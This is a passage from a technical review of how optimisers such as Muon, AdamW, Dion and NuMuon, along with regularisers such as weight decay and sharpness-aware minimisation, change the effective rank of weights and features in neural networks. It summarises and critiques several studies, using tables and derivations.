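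Experiments with two other optimisers, Freon and Kaon, tested whether Muon's exact treatment of singular values matters. Freon is a family of optimisers that in effect raise each singular value of the gradient to a chosen power. A power of 1 gives SGD, 0 gives Muon, and a negative power gives weak directions larger steps than strong ones. On GPT-2, the best-performing powers were negative, and a wide range of powers worked well. Kaon replaces the singular values with random noise, and it matched Muon's performance.

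These results measure how well training goes. They are good evidence that the loss doesn't depend on making the singular values exactly equal, but they don't show that the rank is insensitive to the optimiser. In the two-direction model, Kaon's steps would vary at random, but their average size would not depend on the gradient's strength, provided the noise is positive on average and the same for every direction. Over many steps, the weak direction would then grow about as fast as the strong one, just as under Muon.

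Kaon thus removes the precise geometry but keeps the property that matters for rank. SGD is the member of the Freon family that lacks this property, and a rank comparison would have to compare it with Muon and Kaon at the same training loss. The model predicts that Kaon's weight rank would closely follow Muon's, and that Freon settings past Muon would bring in weak directions even earlier than Muon does.

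## How much does the optimiser change rank in trained networks?

Early evidence suggested that the optimiser matters less than the depth of the network. Huh and colleagues trained linear networks with four gradient-based methods: SGD, Nesterov momentum, Adam and L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients. They also tried two gradient-free methods: CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples sets of weights and moves towards the best ones, and random search, which draws weights at random and keeps those with a low loss. Deeper networks ended with lower-rank features under all six methods, although the rank at a given depth depended on the optimiser.

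Random search takes no gradient steps, so strong directions can't outgrow weak ones through training. Its low ranks must come from the random networks it draws, whose feature rank falls with depth before any training. Depth therefore favours low rank whatever the optimiser, at least in linear networks. But the comparison predates Muon and doesn't show how much the optimiser changes the rank of a nonlinear network of fixed depth.

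### Five comparisons with Muon

Several studies from 2026 come closer to answering this. In their comparisons with Adam or AdamW, networks trained with Muon typically had an effective rank about 1.4 to 6 times as high, depending on the layer and the measure. Jha and Reagen measured features in language models, and Ruan and colleagues measured them in both image and language models. Stupariu and Manolache (*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, 2026) measured features and weights in classifiers of 3D shapes. McGinnis, Hölzl and colleagues (*Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations*, 2026) measured only weights, in networks that each store one image. Dong and Sawin (*Muon^p*, 2026) also measured only weights, in language models.

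| Study | Matrix and measure | Equal loss? | Learning rates | Rank before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and Reagen | Features: participation ratio, entropy rank on squares | Only for AdamW against Dion | Three values each for AdamW and Muon | No; first tabulated value at step 2,000 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Features: entropy rank on squares | Only in a solvable model | Tuned per optimiser | No |
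| Stupariu and Manolache | Features and weights: stable rank, entropy rank on singular values | No | Tuned per optimiser, with weight decay | No |
| McGinnis and colleagues | Weights: stable rank | No | Tuned per optimiser | Indirectly |
| Dong and Sawin | Weights: entropy rank on singular values | No | Tuned per method | Curves from random weights |

The last column matters most for the claim that Muon preserves rank. A higher rank than Adam's doesn't show that a network stayed closer to its initialisation unless we know the starting rank, and only the two studies of weight rank give any indication of that.

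### Language models with wider layers

Jha and Reagen asked how much of a wider layer a language model uses. They trained GPT-style models on 3.15 billion tokens of educational web text and varied the width of the feed-forward layers from 768 to 6,144 units. The model has 160 million parameters when these layers have 3,072 units. For each optimiser they fitted a power law

$$R \propto D^{\beta}$$

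where $D$ is the width and $R$ is the rank of the centred features after the nonlinear function, averaged over layers. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the width doubles the rank. If $\beta$ is 0, the extra units add nothing to it.

The comparison includes two relatives of Muon. NorMuon also rescales each row of the update. Dion gives the directions of an update equal strength, as Muon does, but keeps only a set fraction of them. These are the fitted exponents:

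| Optimiser | Participation ratio, all tokens | Entropy rank, all tokens | Participation ratio, rare tokens | Entropy rank, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| AdamW, twice the steps | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Dion, 1/16 of the directions | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| NorMuon | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Over the eightfold range of widths, the fitted participation ratio grows 5.5-fold under Muon and 1.8-fold under AdamW. The entropy rank grows 7.4-fold under Muon and 3.9-fold under AdamW, a smaller relative gap. The participation ratio gives more weight to strong directions, so under AdamW the extra units in a wider layer seem to add mostly weak directions.

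The rare group contains 49,059 distinct tokens and the common group 30, although each makes up a third of the text. The gap between the optimisers was largest for the medium group, with exponents of 0.24 under AdamW and 0.93 under Muon. For common tokens the exponents were 0.26 and 0.59, but the power law fitted poorly.

**Matched perplexity.** Muon's models also predicted text better, so part of the gap in rank could reflect more successful training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a value of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. At a width of 3,072, perplexity was 34.3 for AdamW and 27.9 for Muon. Training AdamW for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000 lowered its perplexity to 30.5, close to the 30.7 that Dion reached with a sixteenth of the directions. These two models had very different features despite their similar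 loss, with a participation-ratio exponent of 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion. The longer training moved AdamW's exponent further from those of the other optimisers. AdamW still did not match Muon's perplexity at any width, so the study has no comparison of AdamW and Muon at equal loss.

The AdamW exponents also don't show that rank rises and then falls during training. In the widest layers, the participation ratio on rare tokens was 278 at step 2,000, 394 at step 4,000, 228 at step 8,000 and 246 at step 12,000. At all four steps it was lower than in layers half as wide. A single exponent summarises such data poorly, and the ratio between two optimisers depends on the training step.

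Across three learning rates for each optimiser, the exponent for the participation ratio on rare tokens was 0.12 to 0.44 under AdamW and 0.80 to 1.02 under Muon. These ranges don't overlap, so a simple tuning error is unlikely to explain the difference. But AdamW used the same learning rate at every width, while the learning rates of Muon, NorMuon and Dion were adjusted to the shape of each matrix. The best learning rate for Adam-like methods usually falls as layers get wider, so the widest AdamW models may have trained at too high a rate. Consistent with this, perplexity fell with every increase in width under Muon, but under AdamW it rose from 31.7 at six times the smallest width to 32.4 at eight times. Each combination of optimiser and width also had only one random seed.

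Varying Dion's fraction isolates the effect of the number of directions in each update. On rare tokens, the exponent for the participation ratio was 0.88 with half of the directions, 0.67 with a quarter, 0.48 with an eighth and 0.40, about AdamW's level, with a sixteenth. The entropy-rank exponent fell less, from 0.95 to 0.72. Muon-like growth therefore requires updates that contain many directions, not just equal strength across the directions they contain.

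An exponent describes growth with width and not the rank at any one width. For the larger model, with 350 million parameters and feed-forward layers of 4,096 units, Jha and Reagen also give the participation ratios themselves, as medians over 24 layers:

| Optimiser | Before the nonlinear function | After it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 28 | 547 | 28.4 |
| Dion, 1/16 of the directions | 85 | 799 | 24.9 |
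| Dion, 1/2 of the directions | 148 | 989 | 23.3 |
| Muon | 165 | 864 | 23.0 |
| NorMuon | 177 | 811 | 22.8 |

Muon's feature rank is about six times AdamW's before the nonlinear function, a squared ReLU, and 1.6 times AdamW's after it. The features before the function are a linear map of 1,024 inputs, so their rank can't exceed 1,024. The function raises the rank under every optimiser and closes much of the gap between AdamW and Muon. It also changes the order of the optimisers by rank. Dion with half of the directions has the highest rank after the function, but not the best perplexity.

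In this larger model, AdamW and Dion with a sixteenth of the directions have similar exponents, 0.46 and 0.53, although Dion's rank is 46% higher than AdamW's. Muon's exponent is 1.21, which cannot hold indefinitely because the rank would eventually exceed the width.

The architecture changes the size of the optimiser's effect. Cutting the number of attention heads from 12 to 6, with the same number of parameters, raised the exponent for the participation ratio on rare tokens from 0.44 to 0.75 under AdamW and from 1.02 to 1.39 under Muon, but hardly changed it under NorMuon. Jha and Reagen report that switching optimiser had a larger effect than changing the heads in 28 of 30 comparisons. But each time they compare the best of the alternatives to AdamW with a single architectural change, which biases the result towards the optimiser.

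### Image classifiers and a model that can be solved

Training the image network ViT-S with Muon instead of Adam gave its features nearly four times the entropy rank. Ruan and colleagues found a smaller gap in a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, where the rank averaged 16.0 across layers with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

The ordering of the optimisers by rank varied between layers. SGD gave a higher rank than Muon in layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S, and a lower one in the deeper layers. A higher rank also did not always go with better performance. SGD's average rank in ViT-S was almost twice Adam's, but the transformer trained with Adam classified corrupted images more accurately and adapted better to new tasks, and the one trained with Muon did best on both.

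Their definition of the rank doesn't include centring, so a vector shared by all inputs can lower it sharply. If the shared vector accounts for 90% of the energy and 20 other directions split the rest equally, the entropy rank on squares is 1.87 without centring, close to Adam's 1.86 in ViT-S, and 20 with it. Adam's low rank could therefore come from a large shared component rather than from features that vary between images in only a few directions, and the averages alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

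Ruan and colleagues compare the optimisers at equal loss in a model they can solve. It has $m$ groups of $n$ classes, such as ten kinds of animal with ten breeds each. The input for each class has strength $a$ on a coordinate that its group shares and strength $b$ on a coordinate of its own, where $b \ge a$. A linear classifier starts from zero weights and learns by infinitely small steps, without momentum.

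Under all three optimisers, the matrix of centred outputs has two kinds of direction. There are $m-1$ directions that separate the groups, all with strength $v$, and $m(n-1)$ that separate the classes within a group, all with strength $u$. The rank depends only on the imbalance ratio $\rho = v/u$, and for $\rho$ above 1 it falls as the ratio rises. For Muon and Adam, the ratio stays constant throughout training:

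$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{na^2}{b^2}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1 + \frac{na}{b}$$

With ten groups of ten classes and $a = b$, the ratio is 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. The entropy rank on squares is about 54 for Muon and 14 for Adam, out of a maximum of 99. Gradient descent starts at a ratio of $1 + na^2/b^2$, which is also 11 here, and the ratio falls as the classifier learns to separate the groups. Adam therefore gives the lowest rank, followed by gradient descent and then Muon, the same order as in ViT-S.

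For many groups and classes, the outputs of a one-layer network provably have higher rank under Muon than under Adam at any matched loss, and higher rank than under gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small. Slower learning therefore cannot explain the difference in this model. The result does not cover hidden features, and because the weights start at zero, there is no initial rank for Muon to preserve.

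### Classifiers of 3D shapes

Stupariu and Manolache trained three networks on ModelNet40, a benchmark whose inputs are sets of points on the surfaces of objects. One of them, EGNN, is equivariant, meaning its architecture guarantees that rotating the input rotates the network's internal coordinates in the same way. At every layer, EGNN's weights and features had a higher stable rank and entropy rank under Muon than under Adam. At the final layer, the entropy rank of the features was about twice as high. The other two networks showed the same pattern in most, if not all, weight matrices, though the size of the difference varied.

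Accuracy in EGNN also rose from 76.9% with Adam to 82.1% with Muon, so the comparison is not at equal loss. The search over learning rates also chose the weight decay separately for each optimiser, so the two networks may have trained with different amounts of weight decay, which can change the weight rank by itself.

The rank analysis used one trained network per optimiser and architecture, the one whose accuracy was closest to the average of four seeds. It covered only ModelNet40, where Muon's advantage was clearest. On ZINC, a dataset of molecules, Muon did worse than Adam on average, so measuring rank there would have shown whether Muon raises it even when it doesn't improve performance.

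### Networks that store an image

A coordinate network is trained on a single image to predict each pixel's colour from its position. Plain ReLU networks tend to produce blurry images on this task. McGinnis and colleagues attribute the blur to a fall in the stable rank of the weight matrices during training.

Their argument starts from the gradient of a layer's weights, which is the product of the error signal from later layers and the activations entering the layer. The gradient's exact rank can't exceed the rank of those activations. The first layer receives only two coordinates, so its gradient has rank 2 at most, and much of this restriction carries over to later layers. The nonlinear function can raise the rank again, but Adam's updates remain concentrated in a few directions. Muon makes the sizes of each update's directions more equal, as it does in the linear models of the previous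 section.

The test used a photograph of a tiger and a network whose three hidden weight matrices are 256 by 256. The first row below gives the approximate value for a random matrix of that size, and every other value is an average over three seeds. Quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a gain of 10 means a tenfold fall in the squared error.

| Training | Stable rank, matrix 1 | Matrix 2 | Matrix 3 | Quality |
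|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 65 | 65 | 65 | n/a |
| Adam | 10.5 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Adam, after pre-training that raises the rank | 15.8 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 21.6 |
| Adam, with batch normalisation | 66.2 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 19.7 |
| Muon | 14.5 | 44.7 | 30.4 | 24.6 |

The stable rank of the weight matrices fell under both optimisers, but less under Muon. The matrices kept 13% to 16% of their initial stable rank with Adam and 22% to 69% with Muon. McGinnis and colleagues describe Muon as preserving stable rank, which is too strong, particularly for the first matrix. Still, of the five studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that a network trained with Muon ends closer to its initial rank than one trained with Adam.

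The batch normalisation row shows that preserving the rank need not be a good thing. The rank stayed almost exactly where it started, yet quality rose by only 0.1 decibels. McGinnis and colleagues conclude that holding the rank near its initial value hinders learning. The causation could also run the other way, since a matrix keeps its initial rank if training barely changes it. The experiment also doesn't settle the rank of the activations, although they interpret the result as evidence about it. A stable rank of 66 is what a random weight matrix of this width has.

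Muon's advantage in quality was large across other images and architectures. On 24 standard photographs, a plain ReLU network reached 22.8 decibels with Adam and 30.0 with Muon, and a network with a richer encoding of the coordinates reached 31.2 with Adam and 40.3 with Muon. The tuning was somewhat uneven, with nine learning rates tried for Adam and 81 combinations for Muon, because Adam still trains the input and output layers in the Muon runs and needs its own learning rate. The settings were chosen on one photograph and used for the rest.

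Switching from Adam to Lion did not consistently keep the stable rank high. It also gave lower quality than Muon, so Muon's gain comes from more than replacing Adam.

The gain disappeared for some harder tasks. When the network had to fill in detail missing from a low-resolution image, Muon lowered FINER's image quality from 26.8 to 26.6 decibels. FINER is an architecture that already represents fine detail well. McGinnis and colleagues suggest that a lower weight rank may help on such problems, where many answers fit the data.

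### A dial between gradient descent and Muon

Dong and Sawin replace Muon's update $UV^\top$ with

$$U\Sigma^{p}V^\top, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

where $\Sigma$ again holds the singular values of the gradient. As in Freon, a power of 0 would give Muon and a power of 1 gradient descent. They mostly use $p = 1/3$, which turns a tenfold difference in strength between two directions into a difference of about 2.2 times.

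In the two-direction example from the earlier sections, with fixed gradient strengths of 1 and 0.5 and $p = 1/3$, the weaker direction is at 0.54 when the stronger one reaches 1, compared with 0.03 under gradient descent and 1 under Muon. The participation ratio of the product is then 1.54. In this model, the exponent $p$ controls the effective rank.

Dong and Sawin trained a language model from random weights and found that, as in the coordinate networks, Muon slowed the loss of weight rank but did not stop it. The average entropy rank of the model's weight matrices declined slowly under Muon. Under Muon^p it dropped much more sharply, especially early on, and kept falling throughout training.

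The rank comparison used a tuned learning rate for each method but was not made at equal loss. When training started from random weights, Muon^p had a lower rank than Muon but also a higher loss. Approximation error doesn't explain the higher loss, because Muon^p still did worse than Muon when both used exactly computed updates.

The result reversed when Dong and Sawin fine-tuned pretrained models on specific tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters scored 48.3 with Muon^p, 46.4 with AdamW and 41.8 with Muon. They argue that pretraining benefits from learning many directions at once, while fine-tuning needs changes in only a few. But their rank curves come from pretraining, so they don't show that a lower weight rank caused the better fine-tuning scores.

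### The optimiser as a source of inductive bias

An optimiser that evens out its updates across directions doesn't always produce higher feature rank. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and stopped training on each task when the test error stopped improving. All three runs began from the same weights, so any difference in rank arose during training. With 100 hidden units, Shampoo, a close relative of Muon, produced features with the lowest effective rank. The network trained with Shampoo also forgot the least about the earlier versions.

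Pascanu and colleagues had expected Shampoo to produce features of lower rank. Gradient descent calculates the change in each weight as if the others stayed fixed, so it often overshoots and then corrects itself. They argue that these wasted movements push the features into directions the task doesn't need. Shampoo partly accounts for how changing one weight alters the gradient of another, which should confine the features to fewer directions.

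A second experiment complicates this explanation. When a network learned pairs of digits one after another, the features of different digits pointed in more similar directions under Adam than under Shampoo. Greater similarity tends to lower the uncentred rank, so Adam's features would probably be more compressed by that measure. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because they use different tasks, and the first measures the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which leaves out the average feature vector.

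Pascanu and colleagues argue more broadly that the optimiser, much like the architecture, is a source of inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. This argument doesn't depend on which optimiser gives the higher rank. When a loss has a single minimum, the optimiser affects only how fast training gets there, but a neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can reach ones with different features. Pascanu and colleagues therefore want researchers to design optimisers for the properties of the resulting solutions, such as sparse features or resistance to forgetting, as well as for speed.

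The optimiser may also limit what an architecture can learn in practice. Many researchers had concluded that plain ReLU coordinate networks could not represent fine detail, and had designed new architectures to get around this. Trained with Muon, the plain networks came within about a decibel of ReLU networks that used a specially designed input encoding and were trained with Adam.

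## Which regularisers lower or raise the rank?

A regulariser is anything added to training to steer it towards some solutions over others. Weight decay, the most common one, generally lowers the weight rank and can lower the feature rank too. Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers the feature rank through a different mechanism, and can do so while the weights grow. Some methods for training without labels add a penalty meant to keep the feature rank high, with mixed results.

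### Weight decay on a product of matrices

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which for any matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. On a single matrix, this penalty doesn't change the rank. Take the two directions from the earlier sections, with target strengths 1 and 0.5, in a network with one layer. For a direction with target $s$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\sigma)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2$$

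and the minimum is at $\sigma = s/(1+\lambda)$. Both directions shrink by the same factor, so the participation ratio stays at 1.47.

In a two-layer network, the penalty falls on the strengths $a$ and $b$ of the separate layers, while the loss depends only on their product $\sigma = ab$. Since $(a-b)^2$ is never negative, $a^2+b^2$ is at least $2\sigma$, and it equals $2\sigma$ when the layers are equally strong. Adding this up over all directions gives

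$$\min_{W_2W_1=A}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\big) = \sum_i \sigma_i(A)$$

The sum on the right is the nuclear norm of $A$. Training now minimises $\frac{1}{2}(s-\sigma)^2+\lambda\sigma$, and the minimum is at $\sigma = s-\lambda$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda$. Every direction loses the same amount, so weak directions lose a larger share of their strength. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the features of the hidden layer have variances proportional to $\sigma$, and both ranks fall:

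| $\lambda$ | Singular values of the product | Participation ratio, product | Participation ratio, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.38 | 1.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

With more layers the preference for low rank gets stronger. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, give the general formula for a linear network of $L$ layers:

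$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=A}\ \sum_{l}\|W_l\|_F^2 = L\sum_i \sigma_i(A)^{2/L}$$

The sum on the right is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm of $A$ with exponent $2/L$. As $L$ grows, $\sigma^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero $\sigma$, so the sum approaches the exact rank. The formula gives these costs for a matrix with one singular value of 2 and for a matrix with two singular values of 1:

| Layers | One of 2 | Two of 1 |
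|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 16 |

Spreading strength over two directions incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it in one when there is a single layer, but a larger penalty when there are more than two layers.

### Why the rank can jump down but not up

With three or more layers, the regularised loss for matrix completion can also have several local minima of different ranks, where gradient descent can get stuck. Setting every weight to zero always gives one of these minima. With two layers, the loss has only global minima and saddles that gradient descent can escape.

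Wang and Jacot show that the noise in SGD moves a network between these minima in one direction only. Suppose every layer has strength $a$ along some direction. With gradient strength $g$ and decay rate $\lambda$,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = g\,a^{L-1} - \lambda a$$

In a two-layer network, the gradient and weight-decay terms are both proportional to $a$, so a direction with $g > \lambda$ grows back however weak it has become. In a three-layer network, it grows only if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/g$. With $g=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a direction whose $a$ drops below 0.1 decays towards zero and does not recover.

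In matrix completion, SGD can push a direction below that threshold by chance, because each step uses one randomly chosen visible entry. If all the choices fall in the same $r$ columns for long enough, the other columns receive no gradient while decay keeps shrinking them, and the matrix ends up with rank about $r$. Wang and Jacot prove that from any starting point SGD eventually reaches the set of approximately rank-$r$ networks and never leaves it.

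The jump to a lower rank can take a very long time. The paper's lower bound on the probability of such a jump is $(r/d)^T$, where $d$ is the smaller side of the matrix and $T$ is of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$. For a 2 by 2 matrix with a learning rate of 0.2 and $\lambda=0.1$, $T$ is around 50, which makes the bound about $10^{-15}$. In the paper's experiment with those settings, a three-layer network jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps, so the bound is far too pessimistic. Depth helped in a harder version of the problem, where all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps and none of the five three-layer networks did.

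The proof also assumes that SGD may pick the same entry repeatedly, but in practice people shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch. Since the result holds for every $r$, a network that trains for long enough ends at rank 1 or below, which is usually too low for the task. Wang and Jacot therefore suggest alternating periods of large learning rates, which allow jumps, with periods of small ones.

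### Small batches and forgetting

Another argument works for nonlinear networks without relying on multiplying layers together. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, start from the gradient of one fully connected layer on one example. This gradient is the product of a column (the error signal) and a row (the incoming activations), so its rank is at most 1. The gradient for a batch of $B$ examples therefore has rank at most $B$.

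Weight decay multiplies the old weights by $1-2\mu\lambda$ at every step, where $\mu$ is the learning rate. After $n$ steps,

$$W_T = (1-2\mu\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n} + U, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(U)\le nB$$

The first term fades exponentially, so the weights are close to the sum of the recent updates. If the size of the weights settles down, then late in training the matrix lies within a relative distance $\epsilon$ of one with rank at most

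$$r = \frac{B\,\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}$$

For convolutional layers, $r$ is also multiplied by the number of image patches that the layer processes.

With typical settings, the bound is too loose to constrain the rank. A learning rate of 0.1, decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 and $\epsilon = 0.1$ give $r \approx 3.8$ million, while a 512 by 512 matrix can't have a rank above 512. To bring $r$ down to 512 with the same batch size, decay would have to remove about 75% of the weights' size at every step. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is generally loose. They show that it can be nontrivial for a network 10,000 units wide, with batches of 6 and decay of 0.008, though at $\epsilon = 0.3$ it still allows a rank of about 7,100.

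The formula still predicts whether the weight rank should rise or fall, and their experimental results match it. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by SGD without momentum for 500 epochs and changed one setting at a time. They measured the rank as the number of singular values above 0.001 after rescaling each matrix, averaged over the layers. It fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, the batch size had almost no effect on the rank. They saw the same trends in fully connected networks, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer.

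These sweeps are good evidence that the settings affect the rank, but weaker evidence for the proposed explanation. A bound in the millions can't explain ranks of a few hundred or less, so another mechanism must be responsible for much of the low rank. One candidate is the effect of decay on products of layers.

Among networks that all fitted the training data perfectly, test accuracy rose steadily as batch size and weight rank fell. Batch size affects more than rank, so this doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Galanti and colleagues describe rank's effect on generalisation as marginal and think networks can probably generalise without low rank.

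Yunis varied weight decay in his four kinds of network, from 0 to 0.1 for VGG-16 and from 0 to 10 for the others, which he trained with AdamW. More decay lowered the weight rank in all four, but too much shrank the weights to almost nothing. Neither he nor Galanti and colleagues measured feature rank in these sweeps.

### From clustered features to low-rank weights

Galanti and colleagues' bound counts every example in a batch as a new direction, although examples of the same class often produce similar gradients. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) take this similarity into account in *Neural Rank Collapse* and criticise the earlier bound for becoming trivial when batches are large.

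They look at a network that has stopped changing, where the gradient exactly balances the decay:

$$\lambda W_l = -\nabla_{W_l}\mathcal{L}$$

$W_l$ must therefore have the same rank as the gradient. Suppose that at some earlier layer the features of all the training examples have collapsed to $K$ points, each with its own label. The gradient then contains only $K$ different rank-1 terms, so every later weight matrix has rank at most $K$, whatever the batch size.

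If the collapse is only partial, the bound is

$$\mathrm{dist}(W_l,\ \mathrm{rank}\le K)\ \le\ \min_{j<l}\ \frac{M_{l,j}}{\lambda}\,V_{K,j}$$

where $V_{K,j}$ is the average squared distance of the features and labels at layer $j$ from the centres of their clusters, for the best division into at most $K$ clusters. $M_{l,j}$ measures how sharply the layer's gradient curves as the features and labels vary. With $\lambda=0.0005$, the bound multiplies the remaining variation by 2,000 even before counting $M_{l,j}$, so it says something useful only when the features have collapsed almost completely.

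Zangrando and colleagues tested the idea on a small network trained to reproduce its inputs, which came from ten clusters. The weight matrices were close to rank 10 when weight decay was strong or the clusters were tight, and the change to this regime was abrupt. On MNIST, stronger weight decay reduced the share of the weights' strength in their weakest directions and the variation within each class. The theorem can be used to infer the rank of the weights from the clustering of the features, but not the clustering from the rank.

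### Solutions with lower rank than neural collapse

Neural collapse gives $K$ classes a feature rank of $K-1$ after centring. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, show that weight decay can push the rank lower without hurting the fit. They model the last $L$ layers of a ReLU classifier, treat the features that enter them as free variables, and penalise those features along with the weights. With at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes, they construct a solution with lower rank and lower total loss than neural collapse.

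For ten classes, the construction assigns each class one of the ten pairs of five units. The class assigned to units 1 and 2 activates those two equally and leaves the others at zero, so five directions are enough for all ten classes. The last hidden layer has ten units, one for each pair, each with a weight of −1 on the inputs in its pair and +1 on the other three. On the class {1, 2}, the unit for {1, 2} receives −2, the unit for {1, 3} receives 0 and the unit for {3, 4} receives +2, so after the ReLU only the units whose pairs don't overlap with the class are active. The ten resulting patterns are linearly independent, so the rank of the class averages is 5 before the ReLU and 10 after it, and the output layer can separate every class. In general, with $K$ classes, the rank of the middle layers grows like $\sqrt{K}$, while under neural collapse in this model it is $K$.

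The features of each class still converge to one point in the best solution. What changes is the arrangement of the points.

*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends the result to the usual classification loss, with linear layers. Its solution puts the classes in pairs and gives the two members of a pair opposite signs on a shared direction. For ten classes, neural collapse gives nine singular values of 1 in the output table. Pairing gives five singular values of 2 and separates every class from the others at least as clearly. The model has $L$ weight matrices and one matrix of free features, so by the Schatten formula the penalty per factor is 9 for neural collapse and $5\times 2^{2/(L+1)}$ for pairing. The pairing penalty is 10 with one layer, 7.9 with two and 7.1 with three, so neural collapse has the lower penalty only in the one-layer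 model that most earlier theory used.

Garrod and Keating prove that, with enough layers and suitably weak weight decay, at most two singular values of the best output matrix stay substantial, and the rest shrink exponentially with depth. Weight decay that is too strong for the depth drives the whole output to zero.

Yet trained classifiers often show neural collapse. In their model, when weight decay is weak, the loss has no obvious descent direction near a collapsed solution, so gradient descent can settle there. They also show that the space of collapsed solutions grows faster with width than the space of lower-rank ones, so wide networks are more likely to reach a collapsed solution. Consistent with this, Súkeník and colleagues found that strong decay, high learning rates and narrow layers led to a lower rank, both in the model and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while weak decay, low learning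 rates and wide layers often led to neural collapse.

None of these constructions has skip connections, and the conclusion may not hold for networks that do. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result for ResNets and transformers.

### Limiting the directions in each update

Weight decay acts on the weights, but a regulariser can also restrict the updates. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) did this in *NuMuon* to train language models whose weight matrices still work after low-rank compression, which saves memory by keeping only the strongest directions of each matrix.

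They found that models trained with Muon already have weights of low stable rank, although each Muon update has full rank. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the stable rank of the feed-forward weights stayed high for the first few hundred steps, then settled at a small fraction of its maximum, somewhat higher than under AdamW.

Muon's update is the steepest step whose largest singular value is at most $\rho$. NuMuon also limits the sum of the singular values, the nuclear norm, to $\tau$. The best step under both limits keeps the top $k=\tau/\rho$ singular directions of the momentum, gives each a singular value of $\rho$, and drops the rest. When $k$ is at its maximum, NuMuon is the same as Muon.

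Low-rank updates don't guarantee low-rank weights, since twenty updates that each cover a different 5% of the directions would together cover all of them. But Dolatabadi and colleagues found that every weight matrix had a lower stable rank with NuMuon than with Muon. NuMuon's updates also stayed closer to the directions in which the weights were already strong.

The price is a somewhat worse model before compression. A 1.8-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.4 with Muon, 17.6 with NuMuon and 18.8 with AdamW. After 40% compression with a method called SVD-LLM, the order changed, with 26.4 for Muon, 19.2 for NuMuon and 27.9 for AdamW. The trade-off is clearer in the smaller model, where they varied the share of directions in each update and then compressed by 80% with another method:

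| Directions kept per update | Perplexity | After 80% compression |
|---|---|---|
| All (Muon) | 19.2 | 50.3 |
| 80% | 19.3 | 43.7 |
| 50% | 20.3 | 46.7 |
| 25% | 21.9 | 44.7 |
| 5% | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| All at first, reduced to 25% in steps | 20.0 | 33.4 |

The last row is the best compromise. Training seems to benefit from many directions early on and to need fewer later.

Dolatabadi and colleagues measured only the rank of weights. Jha and Reagen's results with Dion, which like NuMuon drops the weaker directions of each update, suggest that NuMuon's features would also have a lower rank than Muon's.

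### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM changes the point at which the optimiser computes the gradient. It first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. To a first approximation, this is gradient descent on

$$\ell(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta)\|$$

For a two-layer ReLU network with squared error, Andriushchenko and colleagues work out what the extra term does to a hidden unit. If the unit's pre-activation on an input $x$ is $z>0$, each step lowers it by an additional

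$$\eta\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell}}{\|\nabla f\|}\,\|x\|^2 z$$

where $f$ is the network's output. With small steps, this alone can't take $z$ below zero on that input, because the push weakens as $z$ shrinks. But the same change to the weights can take the unit below zero on similar inputs where it was only weakly active. Once a unit is off for every training input, its weights receive no gradient from the loss and it stays off. The push grows with the loss, so it is strongest early in training.

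They tested this on a network with 100 hidden units and three inputs, using data generated by a network with three units. With SAM, the number of directions needed for 99.99% of the features' variance fell from 19 to 4. At the largest $\rho$, only 10 of the 100 units were active on any training example. The weight matrix has three columns, so its rank can't exceed 3 with or without SAM. The change in feature rank came from which units were switched off. The weights also grew with $\rho$, whereas weight decay shrinks them.

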